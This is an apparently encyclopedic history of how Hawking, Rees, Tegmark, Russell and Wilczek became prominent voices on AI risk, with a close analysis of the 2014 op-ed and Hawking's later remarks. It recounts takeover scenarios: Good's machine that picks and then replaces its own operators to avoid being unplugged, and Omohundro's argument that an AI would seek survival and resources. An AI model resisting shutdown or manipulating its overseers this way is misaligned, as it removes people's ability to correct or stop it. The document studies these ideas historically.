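# Establishment scientists as public faces of AI risk concern after 2014

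## Who warned about AI before 2014

In spring 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in a newspaper article that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, did not sign the article but voiced related fears from Cambridge. All five were establishment scientists, meaning that their standing came from mainstream posts, prizes or textbooks rather than from work on AI risk.

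Before 2014, the public had heard warnings about AI mostly from futurists and singularitarians. Singularitarians expect a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for humans to foresee, and think people should work to bring it about safely. Many were also transhumanists, who believe humans should use technology to exceed biological limits such as ageing and unaided intelligence. They often discussed the dangers of AI alongside very long lives and minds copied into computers, so readers who didn't take those ideas seriously could easily dismiss the warnings too. But the futurists had taken much of their warning from scientists about as eminent as Stephen Hawking.

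### The ideas behind the warning

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its best-known form in 1965. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, reprints the passage in a book excerpt, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could. The better machine could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Later writers mostly call the result a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

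The argument also depends on a premise that Good did not spell out. Each improvement must not get harder faster than the machine gets cleverer. In a 2008 blog post called "Thinkism", the writer Kevin Kelly raised a related doubt. He argued that some research can go no faster than the physical processes it studies. Cells metabolise at their own pace, and no amount of thought will show by next week whether a treatment adds decades of healthy life. Michael Anissimov, who handled the media for a small Californian charity called the Singularity Institute, replied four years later that a superior mind would learn more from each experiment and could run many at once. Neither man had experimental evidence for his view. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) summarised the exchange for supporters.

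"Singularity" is a looser term. In *What is the Singularity?* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence would end "the human era" and that existing models of reality would be useless for predicting what came next. Vinge expected humans to have the means to create it within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasized the speed of change. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring as much technological progress as 20,000 years at the pace of 2000, which would make it very hard to plan for 2100.

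Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want rather than a flawed statement of it. According to a history of the Singularity Institute on the Longterm Wiki, the Institute worked on this problem for over a decade before anyone coined the term. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a clear example even earlier, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery follows his instruction, which didn't specify that the bottles had to be sellable.

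People can recover from making too many bottles, but if an intelligence explosion produced a superintelligence with the same kind of mistake, they might be unable to correct it. The mistake would then become an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

### Turing, Wiener, Good and Joy

Alan Turing, whose work laid the foundations of computer science, warned about AI on a BBC radio discussion programme in 1951. In his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he said that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He credited the idea to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler. *Mocking AI Panic* recounts that newspapers in the 1940s had already greeted the first "electronic brains" with forecasts that "the controlled monster" would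 become "the monster in control".

Wiener's warning was more careful. He was a professor at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He presented his argument in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* published it the following May. His evidence was draughts programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that a learning machine can find strategies its designer did not foresee, and that it works faster than people can follow, so they may understand what it is doing too late to step in. He concluded that they had better be sure at the outset that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His gravest example was a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the scoring rules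 do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

Wiener thought a machine could escape effective control through speed alone, even if it was not generally superior to its makers, so his warning did not depend on an intelligence explosion. He declined to predict when computers would master chess because he was not a chess expert.

I. J. Good began as an optimist. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wrote that people would then never have to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. People who quote him often drop that condition. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), by the Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, traced the worry further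 back, to a 1959 paper in which Good allowed for either Utopia or extermination and called it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1970 Good wanted an association to study the question. He answered proposals to unplug the machine by arguing that it could recommend its own operators, choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots.

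By 1998, Good had become a pessimist. In a biographical note for a computing award that year, he wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" in his earlier statement should read "extinction", since international competition would stop anyone from holding the machines back. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Barrat found it in Good's papers after Good died, so the change of mind played no part in public debate for well over a decade.

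Bill Joy did get a public hearing. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large American computer maker, and had written software that much of the industry used. In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* ran his long essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy feared that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought enough for an intelligent robot, and he saw only a small step from there to a robot species. Self-replication is a different mechanism from Good's, and AI was one of three technologies that worried Joy.

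Joy traced his unease to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Until then he had considered thinking robots science fiction. Kurzweil responded to Joy's essay in October 2000. He wrote that he shared Joy's concerns but opposed his proposal to give up whole fields of research. He argued that such a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred narrow prohibitions, for instance on machines able to replicate in the natural environment.

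Kurzweil said that the warnings were "not entirely new" and that they drew attention because of Joy's credibility as a leading technologist. He added that he had helped to bring the dangers to Joy's notice, and he likened the stir to the one George Soros caused by mildly criticising capitalism. Kurzweil was an interested party, since Joy had just taken his material to a bigger audience. But in 2000 he had already described something close to borrowed prestige, the credibility that a claim gains from a speaker's standing in another subject. Joy is a borderline case, because he was an expert in computers but not in genetics or nanotechnology, and he called himself "more a computer architect than a scientist".

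### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Summits

For most of the decade that followed, Kurzweil was the best-known voice on the subject. He had built the first reading machine for the blind, and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word "singularity" familiar. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes the book's definition of it as a period of technological change "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil predicted that computers would match humans by 2029, and he bet that by then one would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. He expected the singularity to follow in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, argues on its wiki that the changes he predicted for the early 2030s would already transform the world, so it is hard to see why the singularity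 should take another decade.

Kurzweil hoped that medicine would reverse ageing, nanotechnology would end poverty, and people would come near to immortality by merging with machines or moving their minds into them. He acknowledged the dangers in his reply to Joy, but put humanity's chance of surviving them at better than even.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who held no university post, was far less famous and far more worried. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page, and his blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI grew into the online community Less Wrong. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Salamon and other colleagues described the Institute's purpose in Good's terms, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence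 explosion. The Institute argued that some time in the next hundred years an advanced AI able to make its own robots might displace civilisation, not out of hatred but as a side effect of using up the carbon, oxygen or space that people need. It was much warier of dates than Kurzweil, and told supporters that nobody could confidently call human-level AI either near or far off. Yudkowsky hoped for a "friendly" AI, a superintelligence with goals that would keep it on humanity's side. He did not expect one to come about by luck, and the Institute wanted to pay mathematicians to work out how to build it.

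The two men shared a stage at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that the Institute, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started at Stanford in 2006. It came to draw over 800 people. The programmes that survive on the *Singularity Summit* page of MIRI, as the Institute was later named, mix AI safety with life extension, and a newcomer would have had trouble separating the two. At the first Summit the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks. In 2009 Yudkowsky spoke on cognitive biases and giant risks, Aubrey de Grey on the defeat of ageing, and Randal Koene on why the species needs "whole brain emulation", or copying a brain's workings into a computer.

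Establishment figures also attended. Peter Norvig, Google's research director and Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, spoke in 2007 and 2012. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010. Tegmark gave a 2011 talk called "The future of life", three years before he signed the article with Hawking. The earlier and later spokespeople therefore already had some contact with each other. Attending did not imply agreement, though. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called his 2007 talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event".

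### How the press and researchers took it

Press coverage was plentiful, and its tone was often amused fascination. When the Institute's staff visited the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA in December 2012, the notice to the laboratory's researchers included the Institute's own list of outlets that had covered the Summit, among them *TIME*, NPR, *Scientific American*, *Forbes*, *Wired* and *The New York Times*. *Publishers Weekly* thought Kurzweil's 2005 book was bound to be unconvincing, given the scope of its projections, but was struck that its vision still seemed "downright plausible". That is among the kinder verdicts, since Penguin Random House chose it for the book's own page of praise. The novelist Richard Dooling called the whole prospect "rapture for the geeks", a phrase New Left Review later quoted.

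Mainstream credentials did not always protect scientists from ridicule. When Rees helped launch the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies, according to Brigitte Nerlich's survey of the British press, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023).

Scholars objected to particular claims more than to the general worry. The philosopher John Searle told Kurzweil directly that people could not become robots, because robots could not be conscious. The biologist P. Z. Myers wrote of brain emulation that "It won't work. It can't." Both were attacking transhumanist hopes, and their objections, even if correct, would not make a badly aimed superintelligence any safer. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, criticized the safety project itself. He called the Institute the "singhilarity institute", according to a Wikipedia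 text that Daily Quiddity (2013) reprinted. De Garis thought the danger was real but truly safe AI was impossible, so he found the attempt to build it funny. The economist James Miller replied that the Institute would justify its existence by spreading awareness of the risk, even if it never built anything.

### The sale of the Summit and the change of name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a Californian teaching company with Kurzweil as its chancellor, announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. Muehlhauser said in the same release that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. Explaining the sale to supporters, he wrote that the Institute had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building"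 and that it was now "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a friendly-AI team.

The new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed on 30 January 2013. The agreement with Singularity University required the change, but reputation influenced the choice of replacement. MIRI (2013) reported that in its market research, researchers in particular said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI added that university departments had learned long ago to pick dull, general names, and gave the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Institute for Advanced Study as models.

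This is about as close as the Institute came, in its official statements of the time, to admitting a credibility problem, and it presented the problem as one of labels. Members were franker among themselves. In the Less Wrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one contributor welcomed the change because the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning", and passed on a friend's joke that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler. A year earlier, when a reader asked why Muehlhauser had bothered to compile a timeline of old warnings from Butler, Turing and Good, he answered that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" by showing how many people had developed the ideas. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, suggested that the list could also show casual readers that such publications went back many decades.

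The Institute reduced its public outreach rather than looking for a more respectable spokesman. Anissimov left in January 2013, and MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) attributed his departure to the sale of the Summit and to "major changes" in how the Institute dealt with the public. The Institute's new website devoted its front page to its research and research advisers.

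## The 2014 op-ed: origin, text and publication

The physicist Max Tegmark was about to start doing public outreach while MIRI was cutting back on its own. His book *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the fullest account of how the 2014 op-ed came about, and describes it as the first project of an organisation that he and four others had just founded.

### Tegmark, Wilczek and the Future of Life Institute

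Tegmark, a professor at MIT, had made a New Year's resolution for 2014 not to complain about anything without thinking seriously about what he could do about it. His main complaint was that technology was growing in power faster than people were growing in wisdom. That January, while he was touring with his first popular book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, he and his wife, Meia, planned a non-profit organisation to work on the problem. She insisted on a name as unlike "Doom & Gloom Institute" as possible, and they chose the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

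Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who already ran another non-profit with Tegmark, joined over dinner in California on 22 January. The following week Tegmark visited DeepMind in London, which Google had just bought for about $650 million, and came away thinking that its plan to "solve intelligence" might succeed. The next evening he put his idea to Jaan Tallinn, who had helped to create Skype and had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. Within an hour Tallinn had offered FLI up to $100,000 a year. Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, became the fifth founder soon afterwards.

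FLI held its first meeting at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014, with about thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area. They agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change all deserved attention, but that the first big goal should be to help make AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, a colleague of Tegmark's at MIT who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on quarks, suggested starting with an op-ed that would make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark then asked his fellow physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell to be co-authors, and both agreed. Tegmark did not meet Russell until June, in a Paris café, some weeks after the article came out.

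In Tegmark's view, a few independent thinkers, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, had done most of the work on AI risk over the previous decade, and it had made little impression on professional AI researchers. Many researchers who did worry kept quiet because they feared looking like alarmist technophobes. He says he wanted to change this, but he never writes that he picked Hawking for his fame. Still, the article needed signatures that would get attention, and Russell, as co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the one signatory whom AI researchers could not dismiss as an outsider.

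Despite its famous signatories, the article did not get into a newspaper at first. After "many edits", *The New York Times* and many other American papers rejected it, for reasons Tegmark does not give. He posted it instead on his Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, emailed that she was "thrilled to have it" and would put it at the top of the front page. Tegmark credits that placement with starting a wave of press coverage that lasted the rest of the year.

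### Russell's version, and who held the pen

Russell remembered the op-ed's origin differently. In Ford's interview *Stuart J. Russell*, he said that National Public Radio had called because it wanted to talk to him about *Transcendence*, a new film starring Johnny Depp as an AI researcher. Russell was living in Paris, where the film had not opened, so he saw it in Boston during a stopover on his way back from a conference in Iceland. He shrank into his seat when an anti-AI terrorist shot the professor on the screen. He and his co-authors then wrote an article that was "at least superficially, a review of the movie". He mentioned neither FLI nor an invitation from Tegmark.

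The dates are hard to reconcile with this account. Russell did not name the conference, but a likely candidate is the *Seventeenth International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (AISTATS, 2014), held in Reykjavik from 22 to 25 April. Its programme lists a talk by Russell and colleagues, on monitoring the nuclear test-ban treaty, on 23 April. Blogs were already copying the op-ed from the Huffington Post on 22 April, so if this was his conference, Russell saw the film after the article was online. The radio interview may have come later still. Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), a public radio discussion of *Transcendence* with Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, aired on 9 May.

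Russell was speaking four years later, so he may have misremembered the order of events. Ford (2018) says in *Architects of Intelligence* that he recorded his interviews between February and August 2018 and then let each person revise the text, but few people would check an anecdote against a conference timetable. Alternatively, the radio station may have first called before the op-ed appeared, and that call may have given the authors the idea of using the film. Tegmark does not say where that idea came from.

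The article gives no sign that any of its authors had seen *Transcendence*. They named two actors and referred to "clashing visions for the future of humanity", all of which they could have got from a trailer. They left out the plot, which Baum (2014) summarises in *Film Review*. A dying researcher's wife copies his mind into a computer and connects it to the internet, and the copy comes to dominate the Earth. She finally persuades it to accept a virus that destroys both it and the internet.

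Unlike Russell's account, Tegmark's explains how four people on two continents came to sign the same article, and some reports from the time and soon after support it. In the spring of 2014, Naff's *Cosmic Quest*, published in a humanist magazine, described Tegmark as having "recently rallied Stephen Hawking and other luminaries". In 2015, Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* went further, saying that Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were all "responding to an initiative" by Tegmark. But that column was about FLI's campaign as a whole and never mentioned the op-ed. In a companion piece, Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the same columnist wrote only that the three men had joined Tegmark in the headlines. Both writers had interviewed Tegmark, so they may have been repeating what he told them.

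Tegmark may have written the op-ed as well as organised it. At least one blogger guessed so in 2014, because the text resembled an earlier piece of his in content and style. *Life 3.0* supports this guess. In it Tegmark repeats one of the op-ed's most striking passages, a list of ways in which a machine might outdo people, almost word for word and as his own prose. He also repeats its point that no law of physics prevents matter from being cleverer than a brain, this time using the phrase "quark blobs". This is good evidence but not proof, since a co-author can reuse a shared text. It remains unknown who wrote the first draft, what the many edits changed, and whether Hawking and Wilczek wrote any sentences or only approved the text.

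### The argument, step by step

*Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), the Huffington Post version, has only six paragraphs. It opens by acknowledging that the film *Transcendence* made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and warns that this could be "our worst mistake ever". The film was an awkward starting point because its story depends on copying a mind into a computer, the sort of transhumanist idea that had made earlier warnings easy to dismiss. The article leaves out the plot and adds that events might play out differently in reality.

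To show that AI was advancing quickly, they pointed to self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They called these symptoms of an "IT arms race" and predicted that such achievements would "probably pale" beside those of the coming decades. The prediction has proved correct, but the article gave readers little reason to believe it. Each example did a narrow range of things, and it did not explain how such systems would lead to general intelligence. Russell told Ford in 2018 that much of the AI in the news demonstrated decades-old ideas, and that nobody could predict when the missing breakthroughs would come.

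The op-ed came closer to a real argument when it discussed AI's benefits. It said that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, so people cannot predict what they might achieve once AI magnifies it, though ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. The premise about human intelligence is hard to dispute, but it shows only that progress needs intelligence. Wars also have causes, such as conflicting interests, that more intelligence might not remove.

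The op-ed then warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "might also be the last" unless people learned to avoid the dangers. Armies were already considering weapons that could choose and attack their own targets, and the op-ed noted that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty against them. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and great economic upheaval, a point taken from *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Autonomous weapons and economic upheaval could both occur without superintelligence, however, and they are not evidence that it is coming.

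They based their long-term argument on physics. A human brain is an arrangement of particles that performs computations, and no physical law prevents other arrangements from performing more advanced ones. This is the best-supported step in the article and the closest to the physicists' own expertise. It shows that superintelligence is possible in principle, but not whether or when anyone can build it. They also wrote that there are "no fundamental limits to what can be achieved", which goes beyond their argument, since they had shown only that the human brain is not the limit.

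The op-ed then described the intelligence explosion. According to the op-ed, I. J. Good had "realized in 1965" that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, setting off what Vernor Vinge called a "singularity". The word "realized" presents Good's conjecture as a discovery. Like Good, the op-ed omitted the premise that improvements must not get harder too quickly. It also revived the word "singularity", which MIRI had dropped from its name the year before, and credited it to Vinge without mentioning Kurzweil or Yudkowsky.

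They imagined such machines outsmarting financial markets, inventing faster than human researchers, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people could not understand. They concluded that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". The whole warning depends on the long-term concern, but the article does not explain why control would fail. If a machine manipulates leaders because its owner told it to, the problem is still who controls it. To expect a loss of control, a reader needs a reason to think that the machine would pursue something its makers did not want, and that they could not stop it.

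Norbert Wiener had given both kinds of reasons in 1960, with his points about mistaken purposes and speed, and even Good had asked for a "docile" machine. The op-ed never uses the words "goal" or "purpose". Yet Tegmark explains in his book that the worry is about very competent machines with the wrong goals, not malice, and Russell later built a theory of AI design around machines that are uncertain what people want. Lack of space may explain the omission, although the op-ed does mention the film and the digital assistants.

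An analogy partly fills the gap. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying that it would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here", but the article said that this was more or less what was happening with AI. The analogy works well as a case for starting early, because the time to prepare is before the arrival. But the aliens already exist and have announced roughly when they are coming, while the article gave no evidence that superintelligence would arrive in a few decades. Aliens also have purposes of their own, so a reader who accepts the comparison is likely to accept that the machines would have them too, which the article had not argued. The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, since people get to design the machines.

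The op-ed ended by complaining that little serious research was under way outside small non-profit institutes such as CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and FLI. It said everyone should ask what they could do now to improve the chances of gaining the benefits and avoiding the risks. It did not call for legislation or funding, and it gave no probability or date.

### Two versions and a headline

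The Independent, a British national newspaper, published the article on 1 May. The argument is the same as in the earlier version, but the wording was edited throughout, mostly to fit the later date and British usage. A few of the edits affect the tone or the facts.

| Passage | Huffington Post, April | The Independent, 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
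| Dismissing the danger | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| The aliens' greeting | "a text message" | "a message" |
| The four institutes | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| The name of CSER | "Cambridge Center for Existential Risk" | "Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk" |
| Who should act | "All of us -- not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

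The British version omits the word "small", which makes the neglect look a little less severe. It also omits "superintelligent", which appeared only in the original title.

The order of the names also changed, from Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek on the Huffington Post to Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek in The Independent. The new order is alphabetical, so it probably doesn't reflect who did what. The biographical notes in the Huffington Post version also listed Russell second (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Tegmark's second place in the first byline was out of alphabetical order, which may be a slight sign of his larger part in the work.

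The headline in *The Independent* mattered more. It named only Stephen Hawking, followed by a sentence in quotation marks ending "are we taking AI seriously enough?", which does not appear in the article. The photo caption also named Hawking alone. Newspaper staff usually write headlines, so the authors probably did not choose this one. Readers could still learn about the other authors from the line below the headline, which credited "a group of leading scientists", and from the biographical notes, which covered all four.

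People who shared the article did not always name Hawking's co-authors. Payne (2014) reposted its opening on the robotics site Robohub on 11 May as *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI*, and a reader who saw only that headline would have taken the warning for one physicist's opinion. A blogger who quoted the Huffington Post version in April named all four authors, but chose the heading *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Russell was the only computer scientist among the four, as Ford later remarked to him.

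### The authors and the institutes they recommended

Three of the four authors, all but Wilczek, had a formal connection with CSER. When the University of Cambridge (2014) publicised the article on 6 May, it listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as members of the centre's advisory board, and CSER itself called them its advisors. Rees's closest link to the op-ed is also through CSER, which he co-founded, but neither Tegmark nor Russell attributes any role in the article to him.

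The ties to FLI were closer. Tegmark had co-founded it, Wilczek had proposed the op-ed at its first meeting, and Tallinn, also a founder of CSER, was paying for much of FLI's early work. Readers who looked FLI up that spring reported that all four authors were on its scientific advisory board, and Scientific American described Hawking as one of its advisers in 2015. FLI was also a strange example of a place where serious research was going on, because it had first met only about five weeks before the article appeared. The op-ed was its first project, and its founders did not celebrate its incorporation until 23 May.

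None of this appeared in either version. The author notes listed university posts, prizes, and a book each for Russell and Tegmark, but left out CSER and FLI. The connections were not secret, since Cambridge and CSER advertised theirs. But people who read the article in the Huffington Post or The Independent would naturally have assumed that four eminent scientists had assessed AI as outsiders and picked the institutes worth supporting, when one of those institutes had recruited them to write it.

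## Hawking and Rees: warnings from scientists outside AI

Stephen Hawking and Martin Rees were Cambridge cosmologists, and neither had done research on AI. Hawking was famous for showing that black holes emit radiation and for his best-seller *A Brief History of Time*. Rees had contributed greatly to big-bang theory and held some of the most senior offices in British science. Hawking lent his prestige to the warning about AI mainly through short answers to journalists, while Rees worked through books, public offices and a research centre.

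### Hawking's first warning

Hawking had warned about AI more than twelve years before the 2014 op-ed, in an interview with the German magazine *Focus* that British newspapers reported in September 2001. *Hawking: it's time for GM people* (Carrell, 2001) reported that he feared intelligent computers might take over the world, and that he said people should keep pace through genetic engineering or by connecting computers to their brains. *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (Paton Walsh, 2001) led with the genetic engineering and misquoted him as saying that computers double their performance "every month"; he had said every 18 months. The *New Zealand Herald* wrote of a "Terminator-style future".

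Ray Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, then asked Hawking for his original English words, which Angelica (2001) published on 14 September in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. *Focus* had asked him whether robots or genetically engineered humans were more likely to succeed mankind. Hawking replied that genetic engineering would improve people only slowly, since it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over". He said it was urgent to develop a direct connection between computers and the brain. Angelica blamed the confusion on translation into German and back.

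The correction is mostly convincing, though "misquoted" is a little strong. Carrell had mentioned the brain connections, and Hawking did see some use in genetic engineering. Carrell also quoted him as saying "We should follow this road" if biological systems were to stay superior to electronic ones, but that sentence is not in the words Hawking supplied. It may come from another part of the interview or from a translator.

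Kurzweil had already gone on CNN to answer the newspaper version, according to an earlier notice from Angelica. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, he argued that genetic engineering could never keep pace because electronics was already 100 million times faster than the brain's own circuits. After seeing Hawking's original words, he said they were "more in line with my thinking". So in 2001 Hawking agreed with Kurzweil, the best-known futurist of the day, about both the danger and the transhumanist remedy. The op-ed Hawking signed in 2014 asked for research and didn't mention upgrading people.

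### The BBC interview of 2 December 2014

Hawking's most famous sentence about AI came from an interview about his speech software. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. Intel had just built him a new system, and the British firm Swiftkey had helped with software that learned from his writing and suggested the next word. In the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, its technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, explained that he asked Hawking about AI more generally because this software was a basic form of it. They also discussed terrorists' use of the internet and Hawking's robotic voice.

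The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported Hawking's view that the primitive AI of the day had proved very useful, but that he feared the consequences of creating something that could match or surpass people. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said. He said it would "take off on its own" and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Humans, "limited by slow biological evolution", could not compete and "would be superseded".

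Hawking's argument combines I. J. Good's intelligence explosion with the comparison Hawking made in 2001 between the speed of computers and the speed of biology. It explains how machines might overtake people, but not why people would then die out. Chimpanzees could not compete with humans either, and they still exist. Hawking needed to say something about what the machines would do to get from "superseded" to "the end of the human race", but he did not do so in the sentences the BBC published. He also gave no date or probability.

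The BBC's headline fairly summarised what Hawking had said. The BBC kept the word "could", explained how the subject had come up, and quoted a sceptic, Rollo Carpenter, whose chatbot Cleverbot had fooled many people into thinking it was human. Carpenter expected people to remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". The story spread quickly. RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) appeared in New Zealand at 9.56 a.m. on 3 December, when it was still the evening of 2 December in London. The trade website Silicon UK exaggerated more, turning the end of the human race into the end of "life as we know it on Planet Earth" and suggesting that mankind faced "judgement day". It still told readers that Hawking had given the warning in reply to a question about speech software.

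Hawking's fame also drew general readers' attention to people who had made the same point long before him. An article on the academic news site The Conversation, republished by the World Economic Forum (2014), welcomed the warning from someone "as high profile, able and credible as Prof Hawking" and said it deserved a quick response. Much of the article's response was about Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI who knew far more about the field than Hawking did. Solomonoff had written in 1967 that the dangers of very intelligent machines were serious, and that many people should think hard about them before the machines existed.

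### The Reddit answers

Hawking made a much better argument the following year, when he had time to write it. In July 2015 he invited questions about AI on the discussion site Reddit. Such sessions usually end quickly, but *Stephen Hawking fields questions on artificial intelligence* (2015) explained that this one would run for several weeks because his illness made spontaneous answers difficult. Readers waited two months for his answers, according to Mental Floss' *10 Things We Learned From Stephen Hawking's AMA*. Tegmark reprinted them on FLI's website in October, in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015).

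A teacher of AI complained that his classes always ended up talking about the *Terminator* films, and that the press presented Hawking as a believer in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. He argued that a superintelligence would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with human ones. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

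A biologist raised a harder objection. Animals compete for resources because billions of years of selection have favoured the ones that reproduce. Nobody has bred AI in that way, so the biologist asked why it would want to take over. Hawking conceded that a designed AI could in principle have any goal. But he cited an argument by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its final goal was, because both would help it achieve that goal. That could be bad for people who needed the same resources.

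This supplied the step in the argument that both the op-ed and the BBC interview had left out. Hawking had described machines and humans to the BBC as something like two species in a race, but on Reddit he attributed the danger to a badly chosen goal, which an AI could pursue without an animal's instincts.

Hawking said the important threshold was the point at which an AI became better than people at designing AI, since it could then improve itself without their help. Its intelligence might then exceed ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails. When a recent graduate asked how soon this might happen, he replied that AI researchers disagreed and that nobody who claimed to know should be trusted. Asked about jobs, he said that if machines produced everything, people could live in luxury or in poverty, depending on whether the machines' owners shared the wealth. He thought the trend so far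 was towards poverty.

Some of Hawking's wording is very close to Max Tegmark's. The ants and the hydroelectric project reappear two years later in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, as does Hawking's line that research should start now and not the night before somebody switches on the first strong AI. Hawking was a founding member of the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and in its *Stephen Hawking in Memoriam* Tegmark recalled that Hawking sometimes answered emails faster than Tegmark's own graduate students, so the two were clearly in close touch. Hawking published the lines first, so Tegmark may have borrowed them, or they may have worked them out together. The BBC answer drew little from FLI, since its central comparison is thirteen years older than FLI's first meeting.

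In *The Hawking recursion*, the commentator Chace (2016) thought that Hawking's comments owed a lot to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to Stuart Russell. Their influence plausibly explains the point about goals, which Bostrom and Russell both stressed, but not the warning itself, which Hawking had already given in 2001.

### The Cambridge speech and Hawking's public voice

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million project shared by Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Its academic director was Huw Price, one of CSER's founders. Hawking's speech, transcribed in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, reused a good deal of the op-ed, including its line about AI as the biggest event in history and possibly the last. He also changed the op-ed's prediction that recent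 achievements would "probably pale" beside later ones to "surely pale".

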